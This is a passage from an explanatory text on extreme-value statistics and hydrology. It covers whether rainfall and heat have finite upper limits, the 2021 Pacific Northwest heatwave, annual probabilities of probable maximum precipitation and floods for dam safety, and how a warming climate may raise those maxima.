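Analysts usually test for a finite endpoint by assuming that ξ is zero and calculating how improbable the data would then be. Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2014), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, propose a test that compares the distance from a high threshold to an estimate of the endpoint with the distance from a lower threshold to the high one. The tail is probably bounded if the first distance is unusually short relative to the second, and probably heavy if it is unusually long.

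A result between the two leaves it largely unclear whether a maximum exists. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis note that data compatible with ξ = 0 are usually also compatible with −0.01 and +0.01. In the example above, ξ = −0.01 would mean a maximum of 2,060 mm, and ξ = +0.01 would mean no maximum.

Some common methods of estimating the endpoint can place it below the largest value already observed, according to Fraga Alves and Neves (2013) in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, avoids this by excluding any curve with an observation above its endpoint. But Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022), in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, warn that maximum likelihood fails when ξ is below −1. The likelihood then grows without limit as the endpoint moves down towards the largest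 observation.

Fraga Alves and Neves offer an estimator of the maximum that doesn't use ξ. It adds a weighted average of the gaps between a high threshold and the values just below it to the largest observation, so the estimate is never below that observation. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) adopted it for a machine-learning method in *Extreme Binary Classification* because estimates of a negative ξ may be unstable in small samples. However, the estimator gives a finite value for any sample, even one from a distribution with no maximum, so a finite estimate is not evidence that a maximum exists.

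#### A bounded tail that looks unbounded

A negative ξ implies a finite endpoint, but a ξ of zero doesn't rule one out. Fraga Alves and Neves study distributions that have a finite endpoint even though their maxima converge to the unbounded Gumbel distribution.

Here is an invented example, in which rain can never exceed 1,000 mm:

P(rain > x) = exp[−(x/20) ÷ (1 − x/1,000)]

For small x, the second bracket is close to 1 and the curve nearly matches an ordinary light tail. If we treat each year as one draw, the 100-year depth is 84 mm, the 10,000-year depth is 156 mm and the million-year depth is 216 mm. Rain reaches 500 mm, half of the maximum, about once in 5 × 10²¹ years. Because ξ is zero even though the distribution has a finite maximum, a perfect test for a negative ξ would not detect that maximum.

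#### The oldest women

The same difficulty arises with human lifespan. Fraga Alves and colleagues applied their methods to women who had lived to at least 110. They tested the sign of ξ to guard against treating an infinite endpoint as finite, and estimated the maximum age with and without estimating ξ.

An invented example shows why such data are hard to interpret. Suppose that a woman who reaches 110 has an even chance of surviving each further year. There is then no maximum age, but only about one in a million of these women would reach 130. Suppose instead that survival follows a generalized Pareto distribution with the same average remaining life and ξ = −0.05. The maximum age is then about 140. Of 1,000 women who reach 110, we would expect 31 to reach 115 under the first assumption and 27 under the second, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

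The problem is more visible in athletics records. Fraga Alves and Neves describe a 2008 study by Einmahl and Magnus that tried to estimate the ultimate record for each event. Its table of limits has several blanks because the estimated ξ for those events was close to zero.

### What rainfall and flood records show

About 80% of Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis's 15,137 rainfall records gave a positive ξ, and the average was 0.093. The individual estimates ranged from −0.59 to 0.76, which mostly reflects short records. Longer records gave more consistent results:

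| Length of record | Average ξ | Share with positive ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50 years | 0.077 | 72% |
| 121 years or more | 0.116 | 91% |

All 16 records longer than 140 years gave a positive value, which suggests no upper bound. If rainfall were generally bounded, these records should have shown it most clearly.

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis extrapolated to an infinitely long record and estimated that the true ξ averages 0.114 and is negative in only about 0.5% of places. They then simulated 15,137 records with these properties and the same lengths as the real ones. Estimates of ξ from the simulated records had nearly the same average and spread as those from the real records. This supports the overall pattern well, but the 0.5% is less certain because it depends on the extrapolation and on assuming that ξ follows a bell curve across the world.

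Serinaldi and Kilsby (2014), in *Rainfall extremes*, checked the result with a different method. They used rainfall on the wettest 2% of days in each season at 113 gauges with records from 1900 to 2011 and at 1,898 gauges with records from 1970 to 2011. The average ξ for the long records was between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on the season. Many of the shorter records still had negative estimates after a correction for their length, especially in northern Europe. But no more than 16 of the 1,898 estimates were significantly below zero in any season, whereas chance would produce about 47 if every true value were zero.

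More recent American evidence is consistent with this. The National Academies committee plotted estimates of ξ that Risser and colleagues made in 2019 for gauges across the country, and many were zero or above. The committee also cited a 2018 analysis of more than 5,000 US flood records that points to heavy tails.

A positive estimate of ξ doesn't prove that the tail is heavy, however. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis took a model of daily rainfall whose maxima should, in theory, have a ξ of zero, and calculated the distribution of its annual maxima for a typical place with 87 rainy days a year. The best-fitting GEV curve had ξ = 0.10. The theorem describes the maximum of infinitely many values, and for this model even ten million were too few for a good match. Serinaldi and Kilsby suggest another explanation, that the distribution of rainfall fluctuates with the climate and that mixing its states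 produces a heavier tail than any one of them has.

Both explanations concern how heavy the tail is, and neither is evidence of a maximum. They show that a fitted ξ describes the curve over the range of the data, and that the tail may behave differently beyond it.

#### Horton's missing pile-up

In 1919 Robert Horton expected that large storms would eventually cluster near a limit, which hydrologists could then identify from the record. A century later, large storms have not clustered this way. Hurricane Harvey exceeded some published maxima, and the National Academies committee cites simulations in which Harvey would have dropped much more rain if it had followed a slightly different path.

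A limit need not produce the pile-up of storms that Horton asked for. In the generalized Pareto distribution, storms become more crowded towards the endpoint only when ξ is below −1. When ξ is between −1 and 0, they thin out. With ξ = −0.1, the invented gauge has an endpoint of 260 mm but reaches 210 mm only once in a million years. The absence of a pile-up is good evidence against a hard limit just above the largest storms, but weak evidence about a limit much higher up.

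### Mixtures of storm types

The theory assumes that the largest values come from one population, but at many gauges they come from several, such as thunderstorms in most years and hurricanes in a few. A single fitted curve can then be wrong in either direction.

Suppose a hurricane hits a gauge in one year out of 50 on average. The chance that a 50-year record contains no hurricane is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36%. An analyst with such a record would fit a curve to thunderstorms alone, perhaps with a negative ξ and so a finite maximum, and the first hurricane could far exceed that maximum. If the record does contain a hurricane, that value may raise ξ sharply, and the fitted curve could then greatly exaggerate the 10,000-year depth.

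Deserts have a similar problem, because most years have effectively no large storm and a few have an enormous one. Analysts can fit each type of storm separately and combine the results, but this leaves fewer observations of the rare types, which usually matter most.

### The June 2021 heatwave

Fitted distributions have a finite upper endpoint more often for heat than for rain, because annual temperature maxima often give a negative ξ. In late June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke records by several degrees. Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6°C, a Canadian record, and the heat killed an estimated 619 people in the province.

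Philip, Kew and colleagues (*Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, 2022) tried to calculate how rare the 2021 heat wave was. They fitted a GEV distribution to the region's annual maximum temperatures from earlier years, allowing for global warming. The 2021 temperatures were above the distribution's upper endpoint, so their probability under the fitted distribution was zero. "The temperatures broke way above this upper bound," Geert Jan van Oldenborgh, one of the researchers, told E&E News (*Heat wave 'virtually impossible' without climate change*). Bercos-Hickey and colleagues ran into the same problem when they analyzed individual weather stations.

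Sampling error alone can produce such a failure. Suppose the annual maximum temperature at a station has μ = 32°C and σ = 2°C. The endpoint is 40°C if ξ is −0.25 and 45.3°C if ξ is −0.15. That difference of 0.10 in ξ is about the sampling error for a 70-year rainfall record.

#### Including the event

Philip and colleagues responded by assuming that the heatwave belonged to the same distribution as earlier ones and including it in the fit. This gave a return period of roughly 1,000 years in the current climate. They acknowledged the assumption and said that the event's rarity was hard to state with confidence.

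Including the event guarantees that it is possible under the new curve, but doesn't show that the curve is right. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, report that when Bercos-Hickey and colleagues added the 2021 values, the curve fitted noticeably worse at many stations. This suggests those values came from a different population. A separate study with climate models found that comparable extremes were possible but had return periods of about 100,000 years, a hundred times the estimate by Philip and colleagues.

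The meteorological evidence is mixed on whether the 2021 heatwave was a new kind of event. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes ingredients that the 2021 event shared with earlier heatwaves, such as clear skies near the solstice and sinking air, though several were exceptionally strong. Zhang and colleagues emphasize a difference: condensation over the Pacific had heated the air several days before it reached the region. Forecasters, using atmospheric physics, predicted the extreme temperatures several days ahead. The endpoints failed because the record used to estimate them contained nothing like this event.

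#### Pooling stations

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two earlier analyses made poor use of the data. One averaged the whole region into a single series, and the other treated each station separately, although a single heatwave affects many stations. Zhang and colleagues fitted one model to data from 438 stations from 1950 to 2020. The model accounted for greenhouse gases, drought, ocean conditions, urban growth and the tendency of neighbouring stations to be hot at the same time.

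Without using any data from 2021, the researchers obtained upper bounds that were above the 2021 temperatures at more than 96% of stations. This is a large improvement, and it shows that the original failure came partly from the method. But they built the model knowing which event it had to accommodate, and temperatures at some stations still exceeded the central estimate of the bound. A better test would be whether the bounds hold in the next extreme heatwave, wherever it occurs.

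#### Selection

Scientists studied this region in 2021 because it had just had an extraordinary heatwave. If the world has 100 regions with independent weather, a 1,000-year heatwave will hit one of them about once a decade, and researchers will write about that region. Including the event in the fit makes such heatwaves look more common there than they are, because the event was the reason for doing the analysis.

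Selection can explain why an improbable event made the news, but not why an impossible one did, since a probability of zero remains zero however many regions there are. It can also draw attention to regions where the fitted endpoint happened to be too low. With short records and many regions, there will always be some such regions, so we should expect more heatwaves above their fitted limits. Temperature may still have a physical limit, but the fitted endpoints were poor estimates of one.

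### A distant limit and no limit

The heavy-tailed curve with ξ = +0.1 for daily rainfall at the invented gauge has no maximum, but the same curve cut off at 5,000 mm does. If rainfall follows the uncut curve, the chance of more than 5,000 mm in any given year is about 8 in a million billion. Even a record as large as Hershfield's 95,000 station-years would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing such a rainfall. Unless the record contains one, the data fit both curves equally well, and no statistical method can choose between them.

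Data can show that a limit is unlikely to lie below some depth, and more data can raise that depth. But no finite record can show that there is no limit, because a limit could always lie so far above the largest observation that its effect on the data is negligible. Data can provide strong evidence for a limit only when the limit is close enough to have bent the curve within the observed range.

Unlike statistics, physics can establish a limit even if no storm has come near it. The Earth has a finite amount of water, and the atmosphere has a finite amount of energy to lift it, so the rain that falls on a catchment in a day must have some maximum. But as with Gilman's argument, that maximum may be far too high to help a designer.

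To find a useful limit, meteorologists would need a maximum for each factor in the identity behind moisture maximization. Horton worked on this intermittently until his death in 1945 and left much of his work unpublished. Researchers have done little work on the limiting rates since, and nobody has found the maximum speed of an updraft.

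## How likely is a probable maximum rainfall or flood in any year?

Estimates of the annual exceedance probability (AEP) of American PMPs range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, but they come from studies of only a few watersheds. A true maximum would have an AEP of zero, but published PMPs are estimates, and Nathan explains that their AEP depends on the data and methods used. Australian PMPs were once based on a few local gauges but now draw on storms from a whole region. He suggests that such changes can alter the AEP by a factor of 100 or more.

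### Why a maximum needs a probability

Suppose a dam's owner can afford to widen the spillway or repair a leaking foundation, but not both. The existing spillway can pass the PMF but nothing larger, and the leak has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the dam in any year. If floods above the PMF have an AEP of 1 in 10,000, the owner should probably widen the spillway first. If their AEP is 1 in 10 million, the leak is 100 times more dangerous. A rule that the dam must pass the PMF doesn't help the owner choose, because the dam already meets it.

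A risk assessment also needs the probabilities of smaller floods, since a moderate flood can destroy a dam if its spillway gates jam. Engineers therefore want a hazard curve, which gives an AEP for every size of flood. NOAA's national rainfall statistics stop at an AEP of 1 in 1,000. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many large dams in the western United States, extends its flood curves to 1 in 100 million, and its procedure allows for floods larger than the PMF.

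### Estimates from pooled rain gauges

Hydrologists usually estimate these probabilities by pooling records from many gauges with similar weather and fitting a distribution to them. The National Academies committee found that nobody had comprehensively studied the methods for estimating a PMP's AEP. The existing American estimates mostly cover western watersheds and storms lasting one to three days. In those estimates, the AEP varied with location, watershed size, and storm type and duration.

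At Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the PMP over a catchment of about 1,440 square kilometres has a mean estimated AEP of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 21,000. The highest plausible value is almost 1,000 times the lowest.

The mean of such a wide range lies near the top. Suppose the AEP is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The mean is then about 1 in 27,000, even though the PMP has a two in three chance of being much rarer.

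The width of the range also depends on the statistical method, as Holman and colleagues showed for the Tennessee Valley in their 2026 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They sorted the valley's rain gauges into 14 groups by location, elevation and typical rainfall. To estimate rainfalls with AEPs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, they fitted the generalized extreme value distribution to each group in two ways.

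One method fitted the curve with L-moments, which are weighted averages of the ranked observations. This gives a single best curve, whose uncertainty the researchers estimated by repeatedly resampling the data. The other used Bayesian inference, which gives a probability distribution for the curve's parameters. The uncertainty ranges from L-moments were consistently narrower. Holman and colleagues consider the Bayesian treatment of uncertainty more proper, so the narrower ranges don't mean more information can be extracted from the same gauges with L-moments. Both methods assumed the same family of curves, and the true uncertainty is wider if that family is wrong.

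### The Australian area rule

Australia's national flood guide, *Australian Rainfall and Runoff*, has given AEPs for PMPs since 1987. Its values came from a 1984 paper by Kennedy and Hart. Laurenson and Kuczera reviewed those values for a new edition in the late 1990s. Nathan (1998) summarized their reasoning in *Australian Rainfall and Runoff 1998, Revision of Book VI*.

Laurenson and Kuczera compared Kennedy and Hart's 1984 values with two newer analyses. One was a thorough study of a 1,700-square-kilometre area near Sydney, but they thought that parts of it could not be validated. The other extrapolated from rainfall statistics, and they considered it more reliable than Kennedy and Hart's work. They kept the 1984 values because the second analysis gave results that were not greatly different, and the 1984 values were slightly more cautious and already in use. But they warned that they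 had "no conceptually sound, defensible basis" for recommending any values.

The rule depends only on the catchment's area. The Queensland government's *Guidelines on Acceptable Flood Capacity for Dams* (2007) show it as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. For areas between 100 and 100,000 square kilometres, the line amounts to:

AEP of PMP = area in km² ÷ 1,000,000,000

For areas below 100 square kilometres, the annual exceedance probability (AEP) of the probable maximum precipitation stays at 1 in 10 million. Laurenson and Kuczera gave a 75% chance that the true AEP is within a factor of 10 of the value given by the rule, and treated a factor of 100 as the outer limit.

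| Catchment (km²) | Best estimate | 75% range | Outer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or less | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million |

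These ranges are judgements and were not calculated statistically. They still affect the estimated risk, because Laurenson and Kuczera recommended repeating a risk assessment for each possible AEP and weighting the results. A triangular distribution on a logarithmic scale, peaking at the best estimate, fits both of their limits and has a mean about 4.6 times the best estimate. A PMP with a nominal AEP of 1 in 100,000 should therefore count as roughly 1 in 22,000, and an engineer who uses only the best estimate will understate the risk.

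The 2019 edition of the national guide still recommends the rule. Australian Rainfall and Runoff's *Probabilities of a PMF* describes a project to replace the rule with a defensible method and lists it as "Not funded".

### Arrival and transposition

A better estimate starts from the fact that a catchment gets its PMP only if a sufficiently extreme storm occurs somewhere in the region and also lands in the right place:

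AEP = chance that the storm arrives in the region × chance that it lands on the catchment

Suppose a storm big enough to produce the PMP arrives somewhere in a region once in 1,000 years, and one such storm in 50 would land on the catchment. The annual probability is 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 50,000. A larger type of storm might arrive once in 10,000 years but be so broad that one in 10 would cover the catchment, which adds 1 in 100,000. The combined annual probability is 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000.

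This also explains why the Australian rule makes the PMP more likely on large catchments. Nathan compares the catchment to a dartboard, which is easier to hit if it is bigger. The rule gives the same numbers as a simple model in which a PMP-sized storm arrives once in 1,000 years in a region of a million square kilometres and lands at random. Each such storm then has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a catchment of 10,000 square kilometres, so the PMP's AEP there is 1 in 100,000. The agreement doesn't validate the rule, because real storms differ between regions and don't land at random.

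#### A dam that must survive more than the maximum

The Burdekin Falls Dam in Queensland has a catchment of 114,770 square kilometres, slightly beyond the end of the chart. Extending the line gives its PMP an AEP of about 1 in 10,000. But according to *Modelling the probable maximum precipitation for large catchments* (Roberts, McGuinness and colleagues, 2016), the dam's failure would put 87 people at risk, so the state's guidelines require it to withstand an event with an AEP of 1 in a million. The dam's owner, SunWater, would have to design for rainfall 100 times rarer than the supposed maximum, and the regulations gave no method for calculating it.

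Roberts and colleagues took 122 storms from a national catalogue and estimated how much water each would have dropped on an area the size of the catchment. The PMP amounts to 65.5 cubic kilometres of water. A storm farther west in January 1974 dropped about 70 cubic kilometres on an equal area, although this comparison ignores how the rain varied within that area.

A fitted generalized Pareto distribution gave the PMP volume a return period of about 529 years somewhere in the storm region. About one storm in 10 affected the Burdekin catchment. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an AEP of roughly 1 in 5,300 for the catchment, about twice the rule's value.

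This estimate is very uncertain. The calculation in effect treats each storm in the catalogue as one year of record. The million-year volume for the catchment is estimated at 81.5 cubic kilometres, with a 95% confidence interval from 62.7 to 191.9. The lower end is below the PMP and the upper end is almost three times the PMP, so the storms are compatible with a PMP either rarer than 1 in a million or far more common.

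#### Two fuller methods

Australian hydrologists had already begun a joint project to estimate arrival and transposition probabilities properly. Green, Weinmann and colleagues described the project while it was under way. It led to two methods, which Nathan, Jordan and colleagues tested on catchments of 3,550 and 15,280 square kilometres in inland southern Australia.

Stochastic storm transposition applies the multiplication above to a range of storms. The analyst estimates how often storms of each size arrive in the region, then estimates the chance that each would land where it produces a given average depth over the catchment. Multiplying these two figures for each size and adding the products gives the AEP of that depth. The traditional method also moves storms, but it keeps only the largest result and ignores how often it would occur.

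The other method, stochastic storm regression, starts from how often extreme rain falls at single points, which hydrologists know much better. The analyst uses local and transposed storms to estimate the average catchment rainfall for each point rainfall, and how much that average varies. Nathan and colleagues describe the two methods as largely independent, so agreement between them would be better evidence than either alone. But both rely on past storms from much the same region.

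Hydrologists later used these methods on seven catchments of 1,300 to 114,000 square kilometres in the coastal north of Australia. They found that the PMPs were rarer than under the area rule, particularly for catchments above 10,000 square kilometres. The simpler Burdekin calculation suggests the opposite, but the fuller methods deserve more weight because they model where storms land and how rain varies within them. Regulators have good reason to check the result carefully, because it favours dam owners, who may need smaller upgrades if the PMP is rarer.

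### From the rain's probability to the flood's

A rainfall with an AEP of 1 in 100,000 doesn't necessarily produce a flood with the same AEP, because the flood also depends on the soil and the reservoir. Engineers often choose typical values for everything except the rain, hoping that the flood will then be as rare as the rain. *Fundamental Issues* (Ball, Babister and colleagues, 2019) calls this match AEP neutrality.

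A more reliable approach is to simulate the rain and the other conditions together. In the procedure Nathan describes in *Australian Methods for Estimating Large to Extreme Floods*, a computer draws a rainfall depth, a season, a storm pattern, the loss of water into the soil and the starting level of the reservoir. It then runs the flood model, records the flood peak and repeats all these steps many times. Because the losses and the reservoir level both depend on the season, the simulation keeps some of the natural link between wet soil and full reservoirs.

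Here is an invented result for one dam:

| Return period of the rain (years) | Annual chance of such rain | Chance that it overtops the dam | Overtoppings per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 900 in a million | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 90 in a million | 5% | 4.5 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 9 in a million | 50% | 4.5 |
| More than 1 million | 1 in a million | 95% | 0.95 |

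The total is about 10.9 overtoppings per million years, or a 1 in 92,000 chance each year. If the PMP has a return period of 100,000 years, half the risk comes from storms smaller than the PMP that fall in bad conditions.

The PMF is rarer than the PMP, but there is no standard ratio between their probabilities, because engineers differ in how severe they make the other conditions they assume. In one of Nathan's examples, rain equal to the PMP has a 10% chance of causing a flood larger than the PMF. If the PMP has an AEP of 1 in 100,000, the PMF's AEP is then at least 1 in a million, and somewhat higher in practice because smaller storms can sometimes cause floods larger than the PMF too.

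Stuart and Hughes, two engineers at SunWater, doubt that the existing methods handle this well. In *Atmospheric Rivers, Cyclones and Extreme Flood Estimation* (2022), they point out that the area rule has documented drawbacks but still informs dam upgrade programmes. They also call AEP neutrality and the area rule either untested or merely interim advice. They warn that in the worst case a reservoir could reach its PMF level after much less rain than the PMP.

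### Risk-informed decision making

Over the past two decades, the main US federal dam agencies and some states have adopted risk-informed decision making, in which they judge a dam by the probability and consequences of its failure. Analysts typically plot each dam on a chart, with the annual probability of failure on one axis and the number of deaths on the other. The line marking the limit of tolerable risk slopes downward, because a failure that would kill more people must be less likely.

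The National Academies committee plotted four example dams on such a chart, two above the limit and two below it. No single flood probability would have satisfied the guideline for all four.

Queensland's rule for small earth dams is simple enough to show why:

required AEP = 0.001 ÷ number of people at risk

A dam that endangers two people must withstand the 2,000-year flood, and one that endangers 10 must withstand the 10,000-year flood. This formula applies only up to 15 people. Suppose it set the safety target for every dam, but a regulator required all dams to withstand the flood from the PMP. If the PMP had an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, a dam that endangers 10,000 people would be 1,000 times more likely to fail than the formula allows. If the probability were 1 in 10 million, a dam that endangers one person would be 10,000 times safer than required.

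For larger dams, the Queensland guidelines also limit the risk to the most exposed person to 1 in 10,000 a year for existing dams and 1 in 100,000 for new ones. Even below these limits, the owner must keep reducing the risk until further work would cost more than it is worth.

The *Guidelines on Acceptable Flood Capacity for Dams* give the example of a dam that can withstand the 3,000-year flood. The dam endangers 10 people, and a failure would kill 15% of them on average. Over 150 years, the chance of a larger flood is 4.9%. Enlarging the spillway by 10% would let the dam withstand the 7,045-year flood. This would reduce the chance to 2.1% and the expected number of deaths from 0.073 to 0.032.

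The guidelines value a life at 5 million Australian dollars and estimate the benefit, discounted to the present, at about $156,000. The work would cost about $198,000, so the owner need not do it. Many people will find this uncomfortable, but a fixed standard also limits what owners spend to save lives, and it leaves the implied value of a life unstated.

### The arithmetic of 16,000 dams

The earlier count of expected exceedances across regions has a counterpart for individual dams. Suppose each of the 16,000 or so high-hazard dams in the United States could just pass the flood from its PMP, and each PMP had the same AEP. Multiplying the AEP by 16,000 gives the number of dams that should receive more than their PMP in an average year:

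| AEP of each PMP | Dams exceeded per year | One dam every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 7.5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.16 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.016 | 63 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0016 | 625 years |

These averages hold even if the dams aren't independent. But rainfall from one hurricane could exceed the PMP at dozens of neighbouring dams, so a real record might show no exceedances for several decades and then dozens in a week.

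The table gives the number of failures only if every exceedance destroys the dam. But the reservoir may be low, the soil may be dry, and some concrete dams can survive water flowing over the top. If one exceedance in 10 caused a failure, the top row would mean 0.16 failures a year. However, some high-hazard dams can't pass the PMF, and dams also fail for reasons unrelated to extreme rain.

The top row would imply 64 exceedances in 40 years. People could easily have missed the rain over small catchments, but not the collapse of dozens of high-hazard dams. The good safety record therefore suggests that the typical PMP is rarer than 1 in 10,000, or that most dams can withstand considerably more than their PMP, or both. Half of these dams have very small catchments, for which the Australian rule would give an AEP of 1 in 10 million, but nobody has shown that the rule holds for American PMPs.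 The safety record is consistent with both of the bottom two rows.

### Do such small probabilities mean anything?

The hydrologist Vít Klemeš criticized PMP and also severely criticized extrapolated flood probabilities. He argued that the far tail of a fitted curve reflects mostly the mathematics of the chosen distribution and little knowledge of floods. This objection is strong because a century of data can't establish the shape of the tail. Roberts and colleagues place 1-in-a-million rainfall well beyond the credible limit of extrapolation, even though the Queensland guidelines require engineers to estimate it.

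In Britain, new national rainfall statistics published in 1999 gave 10,000-year depths that exceeded the older official PMP at some reservoirs. A 10,000-year rainfall can't be larger than the maximum, so at least one of the figures was wrong. The environment ministry and a reservoir safety group asked for an assessment, *Some comments on 10,000 year return period rainfall*. They wanted to know whether hydrologists could defend extending relationships that held for return periods of up to 2,000 years, and how to explain the conflict with PMP.

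Supporters of probabilities reply that a fixed maximum is just as uncertain but does not show it. An engineer who gives only a PMP of 605 mm knows no more about rare storms than one who also gives its AEP as somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. *A critical review of probability of extreme rainfall* quotes an older critic who objected to the PMP method on ethical grounds, because it implies that the design is "virtually free from risk".

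The reply is convincing as long as people report the range with the estimate. A figure such as 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ looks like a measurement and suggests a precision that a PMP does not, and an official may copy it into a report without the uncertainty. Laurenson and Kuczera published wide limits around their rule, but Queensland's chart shows only the central line.

The estimates are most useful for comparisons. If an agency analyses two dams in the same region in the same way, many of the errors will affect both results, so the agency can be fairly confident which dam is in more danger. Koutsoyiannis's return period for Hershfield's K of 15 also needn't be exact to show that 15 isn't a limit. Long computer simulations of the weather may narrow the ranges of the estimates if the models produce realistic extreme storms.

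The estimates are much less useful for deciding whether a dam meets an absolute limit such as 1 in a million. Sometimes the uncertainty doesn't matter. If a foundation leak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a dam each year, the owner should repair it first whether the PMP's AEP is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. When a decision does depend on where the AEP lies in that range, hydrologists can't settle it, and the regulator has to decide how much to spend on protection that may be unnecessary.

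## Does a warming climate raise the maximum?

A warming climate almost certainly raises the maximum, because warmer air can hold more water vapour. The standard method therefore gives a higher PMP as the climate warms, even if no new great storm occurs. In three leading projections, PMP rises by roughly 20 to 45% by late this century. Scientists understand the extra moisture well but know much less about how storms will change.

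### Clausius–Clapeyron scaling

The Clausius–Clapeyron equation, a standard result in thermodynamics, relates temperature to the amount of vapour in saturated air. In the lower atmosphere, that amount grows by about 7% for each degree Celsius of warming. If the PMP grows at the same rate, then:

new PMP = old PMP × 1.07^(degrees of warming)

If PMP increases by 7% per degree of warming, a PMP of 600 mm becomes 642 mm after 1°C and about 735 mm after 3°C. At 14% per degree, 3°C of warming would raise it to about 889 mm.

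The equation matters for PMP because moisture maximization multiplies a storm's rainfall by a ratio of moistures. The invented storm that gave a PMP of 605 mm had 60 mm of precipitable water, and the maximum at the dam site was 66 mm. One degree of warming would raise that maximum to 70.6 mm and the PMP to 647 mm. The storm's own rainfall and moisture would stay the same because the storm has already happened. However, if the analyst keeps the usual cap of 1.5 on the ratio, warming would not raise the estimate from a storm that has already reached the cap.

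The energy available for evaporation limits the growth of total rainfall to about 1.5 to 2% per degree of warming, according to the National Academies committee. If the heaviest storms gain 7% per degree, lighter rain must therefore become less common. In climate models, only about the wettest tenth of days become wetter on average across the world.

### Changes in the storms themselves

In the identity P = E · q · w · D, the 7% applies only to the moisture, q. Rainfall increases by the same percentage only if the storm's efficiency (E), updraft speed (w) and duration (D) stay the same.

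Researchers are most confident about moisture. Kenneth Kunkel, a climate scientist quoted by NC State, called it "virtually certain" that the atmosphere will supply more water to extreme storms. The National Academies committee found no basic theory that predicts whether the other factors will add to the moisture effect or reduce it.

Global climate models show little change in the strongest updrafts, but their grids are too coarse to represent thunderstorms. *The physical basis for increases in precipitation extremes* reports that simulated extremes outside the tropics increase more slowly than water vapour. Those extremes are far more common than a PMP, so the result is weak evidence about the storms that matter to dam designers.

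The effect of warming on precipitation efficiency is also uncertain. Drier air over land could evaporate more of the rain before it reaches the ground, but efficiency rises in some simulations.

The evidence on storm size is mixed. In simulations of the United States, large clusters of thunderstorms cover more ground in a warmer climate, which would raise the PMP most for large basins. At more than 80% of the weather stations studied in Australia, however, the rainy area of heavy storms shrank as temperature rose, according to *A systematic review of climate change science relevant to Australian design flood estimation* (Wasko, Westra and colleagues, 2024).

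A particular storm's speed may matter more than any of these. If a storm crosses a catchment at half the speed with equally intense rain, the catchment receives about twice as much rain. Some researchers have found signs that tropical cyclones are changing speed as the climate warms, but others have found no significant change.

Despite these gaps, the National Academies committee thinks it very unlikely that changes in the storms will cancel the effect of the extra moisture. It calls 7% per degree of global warming a "handy rule of thumb" and expects very extreme rainfall to increase faster.

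### Why short storms may exceed the 7% rate

Extra vapour also releases more heat as it condenses, which can strengthen a thunderstorm's updraft. If one degree of warming raised both the moisture and the updraft speed by 7%, rainfall would increase by about 14% (1.07 × 1.07 ≈ 1.14). Storms that last for days depend more on large weather systems, so this feedback should affect them less.

In theory, warming should intensify hourly rainfall extremes faster than daily ones, and Australian observations support this. One study found that the wettest hour of the year became 9.4% wetter between 1966–1989 and 1990–2013, equivalent to 19.5% per degree of global warming. Wasko and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on rainfall and temperature, and their central estimates were 15% per degree for hourly extremes and 8% for daily ones. But in the United States, the wettest day of the year has intensified faster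 than the wettest hour.

American and Australian records contain few storms close to a PMP. Several studies have found that warming increases rare rainfall by a larger percentage than common rainfall. The National Academies committee extrapolated this pattern to rainfall as improbable as the two countries' PMPs. The lowest quarter of estimates gave increases of roughly 7% per degree of warming, and the central estimates gave much more. The committee considers twice the Clausius–Clapeyron rate plausible for PMP but describes the uncertainty of such a long extrapolation as "massive".

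### Projections of PMP

*Probable maximum precipitation and climate change* (Kunkel et al., 2013) used seven global climate models to examine the factors that determine PMP in the contiguous United States. In simulations with high greenhouse gas emissions, maximum water vapour rose by about 20 to 30% by 2071–2100. Changes in the strongest horizontal and vertical winds were too small to offset this increase. The vapour result is more reliable than the wind result because the models' coarse grids affect it less.

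*Effects of Climate Change on Probable Maximum Precipitation* (Rastogi et al., 2017) used a more detailed weather model to simulate 120 storms over a river basin in the southeastern United States. The estimated PMP was about 20% higher for 2021–2050 and 44% higher for 2071–2100 than for 1981–2010. At the Clausius–Clapeyron rate of 7% per degree, a 44% increase would require about 5.4°C of warming. The National Academies committee interprets the study as evidence that PMP increases faster than this rate, whereas Wasko and colleagues list it among results consistent with the rate.

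Visser and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the need for non-stationarity in operational estimates of Probable Maximum Precipitation* that Australia's highest sustained dew points had already risen over the previous 60 years. They then put projected dew points into the standard PMP procedure. The resulting PMP estimates for 2100 rose by an average of 13% with low emissions and 33% with high emissions, with increases at individual places ranging from 4 to 55%. At the sites of 546 large dams, the average increase was between 14 and 38%, according to UNSW (2022).

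This projection shows how the operational estimate will change if engineers keep using the same method. It can't show whether the theoretical maximum will change by the same amount, because the method holds each storm's power constant. The projection also relies on a single climate model. A 2009 study found no significant change in moisture across most of Australia, but it used less data than Visser and colleagues did.

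Hershfield's statistical method gives much larger changes. One global study applied it to 1948–1977 and 1978–2012 and found that PMP had risen by 25% on average, about four times what the extra moisture would explain. Because K is so large, a small change in the variability of annual maxima can greatly change the estimate.
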